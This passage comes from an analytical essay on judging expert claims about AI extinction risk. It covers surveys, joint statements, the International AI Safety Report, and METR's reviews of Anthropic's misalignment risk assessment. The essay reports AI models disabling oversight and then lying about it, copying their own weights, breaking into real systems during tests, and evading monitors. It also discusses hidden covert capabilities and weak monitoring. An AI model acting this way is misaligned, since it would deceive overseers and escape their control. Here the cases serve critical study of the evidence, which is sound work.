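This explanation is plausible for the off switch in particular, because someone who has never heard Hinton's argument could easily assume that the switch will always work. If many researchers haven't heard the argument, a count of their opinions measures how widely it is known, not how well it holds up under expert criticism.

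But worry may also lead to study, as it probably did for many alignment researchers. People who can explain what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde are presumably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but this doesn't show that sceptics doubt astrology because they haven't studied it enough. A third possibility is that some other belief, such as that very powerful AI will arrive soon, makes people both worry more and read more.

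Field's data can't separate these explanations, but they show that familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with opinions about AI risk. The correlation was −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, and −0.30 with the view that we can always turn AI off. Squared, these correlations mean that familiarity accounts for about 5 and 9 per cent of the variation in the two opinions. Familiarity had hardly any correlation with whether participants thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

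A reading experiment tested the first explanation more directly. Participants read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they had read. If ignorance were the main reason for calm, an explanation from a respected expert should have had some effect. This was not a severe test, however, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

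Only about ten of the 111 participants were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's work. They knew the safety concepts and were far more concerned than the other participants, so they may account for a good part of such weak correlations. Only seven of them seem to have answered the questions about beliefs, since every average Field gives for the group is a multiple of one seventh. Seven people with similar backgrounds are not enough to support conclusions about safety researchers in general.

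People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one per cent of all participants agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most of them hardly knew the name of the argument for this. Forty-three per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic principle of machine learning that many people use every day without using the name.

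AI Impacts has better evidence on this point because its sample was much larger. It asked participants how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities of catastrophe, while those who had thought about it little or very little still gave a median of 5 per cent. So researchers who have thought more about the subject are only slightly more worried, if at all. Ignorance may explain why some researchers trust that AI could be switched off, but it probably doesn't explain why the profession is divided about the risk as a whole.

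### Objections to asking for a number

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked participants to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most participants had analysed the risk carefully, and said that getting useful answers would require funding people to do so. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

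O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are and how much their views differ, and leaves them no room to describe the risks in their own way. The team wanted to learn what researchers are concerned about now, and did not treat their answers as forecasts.

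Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair for one question, which all participants received, about how good or bad advanced AI would be if it existed. But the three questions directly about extinction or disempowerment did not include the assumption, and their median answers were no lower. His point about careful analysis is more serious, because participants were guessing, and averaging thousands of guesses reduces random errors but not a mistake that most participants share.

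AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That would be very reassuring if it were true, but the survey shows that it is false. This holds even if the 5 per cent figure is inaccurate, as long as respondents answered sincerely. Second, as in the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, governments have to guess anyway, and the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. This second reason is weaker, because AI researchers are not well informed about every part of the question.

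AI Impacts also responds to the suggestion that people say 5 per cent when they mean something tiny. It argues that a person who thinks the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to write a whole number, would write 0 or 1. That seems right, but it does not show that people who write 5 have a particular reason to choose it over 2 or 10.

Critics also suspect that worried people were more likely to take part, and note that AI Impacts has received money from funders concerned about extinction. Such bias would matter, but the median was 5 per cent among people who had hardly thought about the subject, which is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce that figure. Nearly everyone who began the survey finished it, so the questions about extinction did not drive many people away.

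AI Impacts estimates that about 15 per cent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, as Dietterich did. Suppose that all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 per cent chance. Out of 100 people who looked, 85 answered, and 58 per cent of those, or about 49 people, gave at least 5 per cent. The median for all 100 would then fall just below 5 per cent. This worst case is very unlikely, because people abandon surveys for many reasons and many of them probably left before the page that first mentioned extinction. The calculation shows that the headline figure would hold under almost any bias of this kind, but only by a small margin. It doesn't account for the much larger number of people who never opened the survey.

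Such bias could be larger in the London survey, which didn't pay respondents and had a lower response rate. AI Impacts puts the London rate at 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for its own survey. This comparison is slightly unfair because the 4 per cent includes only the responses that the London team analysed, while the 15 per cent includes everyone who answered any question. The closest London equivalent is probably the 7.6 per cent who started the survey, which is about half the AI Impacts rate.

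### Who counts as another expert

Depending on which group they cite, an advocate could report that experts unanimously accept, mostly accept or reject the claim that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. If "serious" means at least 5 per cent, all the safety leaders agree, since the lowest of their 59 estimates was exactly 5 per cent. A modest majority of authors in the six AI conferences and journals also agree. There may be no such agreement among language specialists. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of people who publish at computational linguistics conferences, in which 64 per cent rejected the statement that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. However, only about 5 per cent of those researchers took part, and the statement named no probability.

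Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts should have included the main AI ethics conferences in its survey. Researchers who publish there study the harms AI is already causing, and many might have ranked extinction lower. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email, though AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

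People outside AI research can be more confident about its future than those inside it. In a survey of 475 AAAI members that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of its participants expected systems like AGI within a few years, and that a sizeable minority feared losing control of them. O'Donovan and colleagues would predict this difference, because sociologists have found that people who work closely with a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step away. Anthropic's staff are an exception if Samuel Marks is right that the most senior among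 them are the most concerned.

No way of choosing which experts to survey is neutral, either. A survey of the people who know the safety arguments best will mostly reach people who found those arguments convincing enough to study, while a survey of everyone who publishes on AI will include many who have never considered them. Neither group includes many epidemiologists or political scientists, although the extinction claim depends on their fields too.

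An advocate who chooses which group of experts to count after seeing the results can make a consensus appear or disappear. The best protection is to ask which group someone means, and why its members should know, before hearing what they think. For the claim that AI systems will resist being switched off, a survey of researchers who test for that behavior would be worth more than another survey of AI authors in general. No existing profession is the right one to ask for a single probability of extinction, so even a unanimous answer from any of them would settle little.

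## Joint statements and the International AI Safety Report

A survey combines answers that researchers gave separately, while a joint statement is a single text that many people sign. The text can therefore contain only what every signer will accept, and the list of names doesn't show how each signer came to accept it. Advocates still like to cite joint statements because several hundred signers, some with Nobel Prizes, seem to settle the consistency question.

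### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers say that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The archived page of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) divides the signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Hinton, Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are in the first group. The second includes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, along with philosophers, physicists, lawyers and the musician Grimes. A few signers, such as Stephen Luby, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, study the later steps of an extinction scenario. According to *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, executives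 from Microsoft and Google signed, but none from Meta, where LeCun then worked, did.

A list like this is better than an anonymous "experts say", because anyone can look up the signers, but it is harder to tell what they assert. The sentence combines a factual claim, that AI poses some risk of extinction, with a value judgement, that reducing this risk deserves as much attention as preventing pandemics. It contains no probability, date, cause or policy. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent could sign it, since that means eight million expected deaths among eight billion people, and so could someone who thinks it is 50 per cent. Someone who thinks it is 10 per cent might refuse because they believe nothing useful can be done about it or the money would save more lives elsewhere. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many people hold any particular view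 of the odds.

This vagueness suited the organisers, who wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the danger seriously. Their own headline was less careful. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about its size. The signers had only put the two dangers on the same list of priorities, as a hospital might prioritise both strokes and surgical infections without believing that they kill equally many patients.

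### Andrew Ng's objection

Ng, who had joined LeCun in opposing the six-month pause, replied a week later in a public letter, *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), saying he struggles to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepts that it brings other risks, including bias, inaccurate answers, lost jobs and concentration of power, but expects the benefits to be far greater.

This is mainly a backup evidence question. Ng wants to know how AI would kill everyone, and the one-sentence statement is too short to explain it. His failure to see a way is only weak evidence that there isn't one, since he hadn't yet heard the signers' arguments in detail. But once he asks, anyone who cites the statement has to supply those arguments.

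He also reports several other people's criticisms, which concern different parts of the sentence. The computer scientist Chris Manning says that a large, quiet majority of the AI community does not share the views of the "loud" people who talk about extinction. This factual claim about agreement is only partly right, because the median AI researcher surveyed later that year gave a 5 per cent chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The linguist Emily Bender calls such talk a distraction from discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes. Her objection is to the value judgement, and someone could accept or reject it regardless of how likely they think extinction is.

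Ng respected several of the signers so much that he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and he promised to talk to people who saw a danger and report what he learned. This was a sensible response to a statement without evidence, since the signers' names gave him reason to look into the question but little reason to change his answer.

### The statement about Anthropic

Three and a half years later, the Center for AI Safety led a very different statement. It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public in a share sale that raised more than $81 billion, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and more than 1,000 by 24 November.

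*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

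At least 16 of them had also signed the 2023 statement, including the physicist Max Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Amodei and five of his co-founders signed it too. People who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority had come to opposite conclusions about what to do, which shows that the 2023 statement committed them to little.

The 2026 statement makes several claims, and they need different experts.

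| Claim | Kind of claim | Signers with relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI | Conduct | AI researchers who can interpret what it publishes |
| It has weakened its safety pledges | Conduct | Anyone who compares the old and new versions |
| It lobbies for self-serving regulation | Conduct and motive | Legal scholars such as Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe |
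| Self-improving AI could escape human control | Technical safety | AI safety researchers such as Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell |
| Anthropic is not a safe AI company | Both | Few people know enough about both |
| People must reject its attempt to amass power | Value judgement | No profession has the last word |

The best-known signers are not always the most useful to cite. Judea Pearl won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning about probability and causes, which qualifies him to discuss what AI systems can and can't do, but not how a company keeps its promises. Steven Pinker studies language and the human mind, and has no special expertise in AI systems or company promises. Tegmark does research on AI and chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's dangers, so he has probably followed the companies more closely than most professors. Oliver Hart won the Nobel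 Prize in economics for work on contracts, so he is a better person to cite on whether a promise to pause will survive pressure from shareholders. The three Fields medallists, James Maynard, David Mumford and Peter Scholze, are among the world's best mathematicians, but they have no more expertise on Anthropic than other intelligent people who read the news.

The statement is weaker evidence on technical safety than it may appear. The signers attribute the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so they can sign without believing it. People could call the company dishonest whether they think it is taking a terrible risk or frightening people for profit with a false warning, and both groups may have signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the coalition includes accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible, as well as safety researchers.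 The thousand signatures therefore don't show that a thousand people believe self-improving AI is dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which publicized the statement, opens with the claim that "Experts agree" the pursuit of self-improving AI will rapidly create systems nobody can control. It cites no survey or other source for this. It also attributes to the statement a sentence about curbing Anthropic's political influence that does not appear in the published text. This matters to the opinion question because a signer who dislikes the company's marketing may not want its political influence curbed.

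The claims about conduct are better supported because they rest on documents. The Future of Life Institute points to Anthropic's filing for the share sale, in which the company says it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration. The institute also lists the company's decision in February 2026 to abandon promises to pause unsafe development, and its refusal to support a California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions. Readers can check these documents instead of relying on anyone's reputation. The word "quietly" is harder to defend, since CNN covered the weakened pledges that same month.

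Calling Anthropic "reckless" requires a further argument. Bengio has said that Anthropic believes it must stay at the frontier to do any good. If this belief is correct, the company can warn about a technology and build it without contradicting itself, as a laboratory can warn about a virus and grow samples of it to make a vaccine. Whether the belief is correct depends largely on what Anthropic's competitors would do if it stopped, and few of the signers have special knowledge of that.

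A critic might also question the motives of signers such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. His interest as a rival is a reason to check what he says, but it can't undermine a charge based on Anthropic's own filing.

### What the Safety Report adds

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 started a different kind of joint document, the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as its chair. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February. Over 30 people wrote it, and more than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. A summary by the think tank BISI, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gives the report's length as 220 pages, with 1,451 references.

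The contributors hold very different opinions. Hinton was a senior adviser, and so was Narayanan, who thinks extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Kapoor was one of the writers. Thomas Dietterich, another senior adviser, declined to take the AI Impacts survey because he found its questions slanted towards doom, and he later signed the statement about Anthropic. Anthropic was one of the companies that reviewed the text.

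Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They say this would be possible if the systems had sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. They judged that, as of the end of 2025, AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving.

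Their evidence comes mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In another, a model copied what appeared to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a network has learned) to a new server. But models that behaved like this usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, which an escaping system would probably have to do. However, the length of the tasks that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

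Bengio and colleagues record that some researchers consider catastrophic outcomes implausible, either because they expect AI never to become capable enough or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the Report as finding that experts' views of the likelihood vary widely. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a risk "with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" instead of trying to average these views, and say there is not yet enough evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies will lead to it.

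This document lets readers answer most of Walton's questions. Those who doubt the experiments can check the references for backup evidence, and the same pages show how limited the experiments were. Readers can also check the claims for consistency with other experts' views, because the text includes the dissenters, whereas a list of signatures leaves out everyone who refused to sign. On the field question, the document covers jobs and weapons, and its advisers included economists and specialists in biology. This is close to Ballantyne's proposal that people from different fields work together on hybrid questions. The 2023 sentence names its experts but does not help readers answer any of these questions.

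On the opinion question, it isn't accurate to say that a hundred experts, or Bengio, assert each sentence of the Report. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, Bengio, any individual contributor or any government. Reviewers commented on drafts, and the writers adopted their suggestions "where appropriate". In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given two days after his UN panel published its first findings, he told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI agents had recently done things that would be crimes if a human did them. Sceptics misrepresent Bengio if they quote the calmer Report as his opinion, and so do campaigners if they quote the speech as the findings of an international scientific assessment.

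A long review also takes time, and the writers used only evidence published before December 2025. They described agents that could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, but by late 2026 agents were often finishing day-long ones. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly and co-chaired by Bengio, examined the July attack on Hugging Face. In its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

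This evidence is newer and more worrying, but the two documents define loss of control differently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The February definition also requires that there be no clear way to regain control, and people did stop the July attack. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but adds that uncertainty about whether one will happen is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

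### Why more names may add little

Bengio signed the 2023 statement, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Hinton signed the statement and advised on the Report. Someone who cites all three may count them as independent sources, even though they involve some of the same people discussing some of the same experiments.

Suppose thirty neighbours tell you that the bridge is closed. You can be almost certain it is if each of them has walked down to the river and seen it, but if they all heard it from the same postman, their reports together are no more reliable than his word alone.

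One expert with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability of a claim from 5 to about 9.5 per cent. If a second expert with the same ratio agrees independently, so that a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other, the ratios multiply. The prior odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 per cent. If the second expert only repeats the first, the second expert's ratio is 1, because they would have repeated the first whether the claim was true or false, and the probability stays at about 9.5 per cent.

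With ten independent experts of this kind, the odds would be 1,024 to 19, and the probability 98 per cent. Hardly anyone thinks ten signatures could settle whether AI threatens humanity, so people evidently don't treat signers as independent. They are right not to, because AI researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and hear the same arguments from the same few pioneers. People who sign a public list later can also see the earlier names, which may be part of why they sign.

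A joint statement is stronger evidence when its signers come from opposed camps, because they are less likely to share the same mistakes. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Hendrycks presented it as a strength that people in the 2026 coalition "disagree on almost everything". This is a strength for the claims they all accept, but people may sign a statement with several claims for different reasons. A campaigner for a pause may have signed because Anthropic is racing, and an accelerationist because the company lobbies for regulation. Each claim would then have fewer independent supporters than there are signers.

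### Followers who check

An expert who follows another can still add evidence for a claim if she is careful enough to meet Goldman's condition, that she would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. For example, a young engineer might usually accept her supervisor's calculations, but rework the important ones and sometimes refuse to sign. She isn't independent of him, since she works from his figures, but her signature is still some evidence that a calculation is right, because she would have been less likely to sign a bad one.

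Suppose the second expert hears the first one's claim, checks it, and endorses it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. This expert defers too easily, but the endorsement still has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Combined with the first expert's ratio of 2, that gives odds of 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent, which is roughly halfway between the results for a pure follower and an independent expert. A refusal to endorse would be even more informative, because it has probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. It would reduce the odds to 0.5 to 19, or under 3 per cent.

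People can also be selective about whom they follow. A computer scientist who can't assess every argument about alignment may know which of her colleagues are careful, and sign a joint statement only when they do. Her choice carries some information even if she never reads the underlying papers.

This reply is sound, but it is hard to apply to a list of signatures because the list omits refusals. If experts sign a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.6, a list of 600 names could come from about 670 invitations for a true claim or 1,000 for a false one. Survey organisers at least report how many people they invited. The organisers of the 2026 statement let anyone sign through a form on their website, so nobody knows how many people read it and decided not to sign.

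It also matters what the signers could check. To check the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges, any signer could have compared two versions of a policy in an afternoon. The 2023 sentence came without an argument, so its signers had to rely on what they already believed. Reviewers of the Safety Report had drafts and references, so they had a good chance to catch errors.

Even careful checking mostly catches errors of reasoning. If every reviewer relies on the same misleading published experiments, they may all approve the same wrong conclusion. A small group with different evidence, such as a company's internal records, could then add more than another hundred reviewers of the public literature would.

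## Anthropic's low-risk claim, METR's review and the question of evidence

AI companies hold internal records that no review of published studies can include. In August 2026, Anthropic used such records in its *Risk Report* (2026) to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was "low" as of 15 July. Misalignment means that AI models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim in October. Its reviewers thought the conclusion was probably right but that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

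People who cite Anthropic argue that the risk is probably low because Anthropic says it is and knows its own models best. In September, Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, while worrying about future ones, but he offered little evidence. Anthropic's assessment is 186 pages long, so critics can press the backup evidence question much harder than they could with Hinton or LeCun.

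### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic considered only the worst outcomes, in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes serious harm more likely later. The company lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide flaws in code for a later model to exploit, or copy itself to outside computers.

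The assessment centres on two models, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company previously rated the risk "very low" and raised that rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic's argument has eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight without anyone noticing. Anthropic then argues that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely to exist, and that its safeguards would probably stop most harmful attempts. The last two claims are that its list of dangers is sufficient and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making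 a model misaligned.

The evidence includes experience with earlier models, tests of current models' behaviour, and monitoring of their use inside the company. Anthropic also trained some models to misbehave. Their misbehaviour wasn't subtle, which suggests that staff would notice such misbehaviour in a real model, though the company became less sure of this after the attack on Hugging Face.

Much of this evidence consists of searches for trouble that found nothing catastrophic, so its value depends on how good the searches were. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, or odds of 1 to 9. If the company's checks would catch such a fault nine times in ten, and a sound model would always pass, then finding nothing lowers the odds to 0.1 to 9, or about 1 per cent. If the checks would catch it only half the time, the probability falls to about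 5 per cent. If the model can always hide the fault, finding nothing is no evidence, and the probability stays at 10 per cent.

Most of the other claims therefore depend on the first. Anthropic includes this problem in its list of limitations, acknowledging that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### Three levels of evidence

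When a heating engineer says that a boiler has a cracked heat exchanger, the householder may have only the engineer's word for it. The evidence is stronger if a second engineer, who isn't selling boilers, has also seen the crack, and stronger still if the householder has a photograph to show anyone. The same three levels apply to the evidence about Anthropic's claim.

| Evidence | Who could examine it |
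|---|---|
| The eight claims and the reasoning that connects them | Anyone |
| A published transcript of Claude attacking a real system | Anyone |
| Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version | Anthropic and METR's reviewers |
| Internal monitoring records, and Model 2 itself | Anthropic; METR's October reviewers used only its written account |

Readers can examine the reasoning without inside knowledge. For instance, the claim that the list of eight dangers is sufficient depends on Anthropic's staff having thought of everything important, so anyone who can describe a ninth danger has an objection to it.

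Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them online. Anthropic judges that the models kept to the exercises and never tried to conceal what they had done. Readers can compare this judgement with the transcript, which became public in September, but can't check whether the company missed other incidents.

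Anthropic's first search missed an incident. The company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which led them to the fourth incident. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious. Preparing for METR's review had improved the evidence before METR gave any opinion.

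Anthropic's honesty matters a great deal for the part of the evidence that only it can see. The company has an obvious interest in a low rating, but it has also published embarrassing facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the same assessment, an eleven-month gap in the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build biological weapons. This admission is a reason to think Anthropic is honest, but also to doubt that its safeguards always work as intended.

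The assessment also includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent. A model hiding its misalignment would have a strong reason to approve an argument that it was safe, so Claude's approval would be very weak evidence that the argument is sound. If Claude pointed out a mistake in the reasoning, however, readers could check it themselves.

### METR's verdict

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work for METR "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, which contained material missing from the public one. They could therefore judge whether the evidence Anthropic described supported its claims, but not whether the descriptions were accurate.

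Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR (2026) had already objected in March that Anthropic's tests for misalignment might not be sensitive enough.

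The owner of an old van might say it is safe because the brakes are good. A mechanic might doubt the brakes but agree that the van is safe for now because its engine can't push it faster than walking pace. The doubt about the brakes is an undercutter for the owner's argument, and the weak engine is a separate argument for the same conclusion. A rebutter would be evidence that the van is dangerous, such as a fuel leak.

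Jurkovic and colleagues accept Anthropic's conclusion that the risk is low, but mostly for a different reason than the one Anthropic gives. Their review challenges Anthropic's argument without disputing its conclusion, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic's models are dangerous, as some critics claim. Nor is it an endorsement of Anthropic's safety work, as some supporters claim.

That reason also affects how long the conclusion will hold. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough, it has to be assessed again for every more capable model, even if the safeguards haven't changed. Good safeguards or reliable alignment might have kept the risk low for longer. The October verdict is about the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and nobody should cite it as a verdict on later ones.

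The reviewers can consistently accept the claim and criticise the evidence because the two judgements involve different standards of proof. A best guess needs little more than a preponderance of evidence, but Anthropic would need something closer to proof beyond reasonable doubt to rule out misalignment confidently. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may be satisfied with the lower standard, while a government deciding whether a company may build a more powerful model could reasonably ask for the higher one.

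METR had made a similar judgement in May about a different part of Anthropic's February risk report. In that part, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR (2026) found that a survey of how people at the company used the model provided little evidence for this. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

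METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

### The examples that readers cannot see

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its August assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues read them and thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omissions slanted the public version, because someone who read only that version would have trusted the monitoring too much even if they reasoned perfectly. Omitting examples at random would have made it less informative without slanting it.

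This doesn't show that Anthropic intended to mislead anyone. A company might have good reasons to withhold an account of how a model got past a monitor, because it could help someone repeat the trick. But readers will be overconfident whatever the motive was.

Readers who hear only that the monitoring is "weaker" will find it hard to correct for this, because they know the direction of the error but not its size. In the earlier calculation, checks that caught 90 per cent of serious faults reduced a 10 per cent suspicion to about 1 per cent. If the checks actually catch 80 per cent, the suspicion falls only to about 2 per cent, and if they catch 50 per cent, it falls only to about 5 per cent.

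Readers also depend on METR as both a witness and an expert. Its reviewers are witnesses when they report that the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and Anthropic would have noticed a mistake. The company had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers are giving an expert opinion when they infer from the examples that the monitoring is weak. Another expert might interpret the same examples differently, but the public has no way to find out.

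This difficulty was greater in November, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff had much better access this time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its account of what it saw.

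METR reduces this problem by listing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, similarly states whether redacted information mattered to its conclusions. Such a list shows readers where they are relying on METR's word, but it can't replace the evidence.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what a public summary can leave out. In the public version of its August assessment, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

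METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording accurately reported Anthropic's central estimate but hid how close it was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

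### Whether METR deserves trust

METR does well on the expertise question. It has measured the length of tasks that many Claude models can complete, and has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because it judged the models' capabilities to be limited, and this experience bears most directly on that judgment. The field question is also easier here than it was for Hinton or Christiano, because the claim is about existing models rather than the future of humanity.

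However, an expert reviewer can judge only what the company provides, and METR's access has varied. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received internal materials and written answers and interviewed staff. For its October 2026 review, it had one document. METR's agreement is much stronger support in the first case, so anyone who cites a METR review should mention what the reviewers saw.

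The trustworthiness question is harder. In September Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no and offers several kinds of evidence.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

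Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof. The funding trail is weaker evidence than the social ties, which METR acknowledges.

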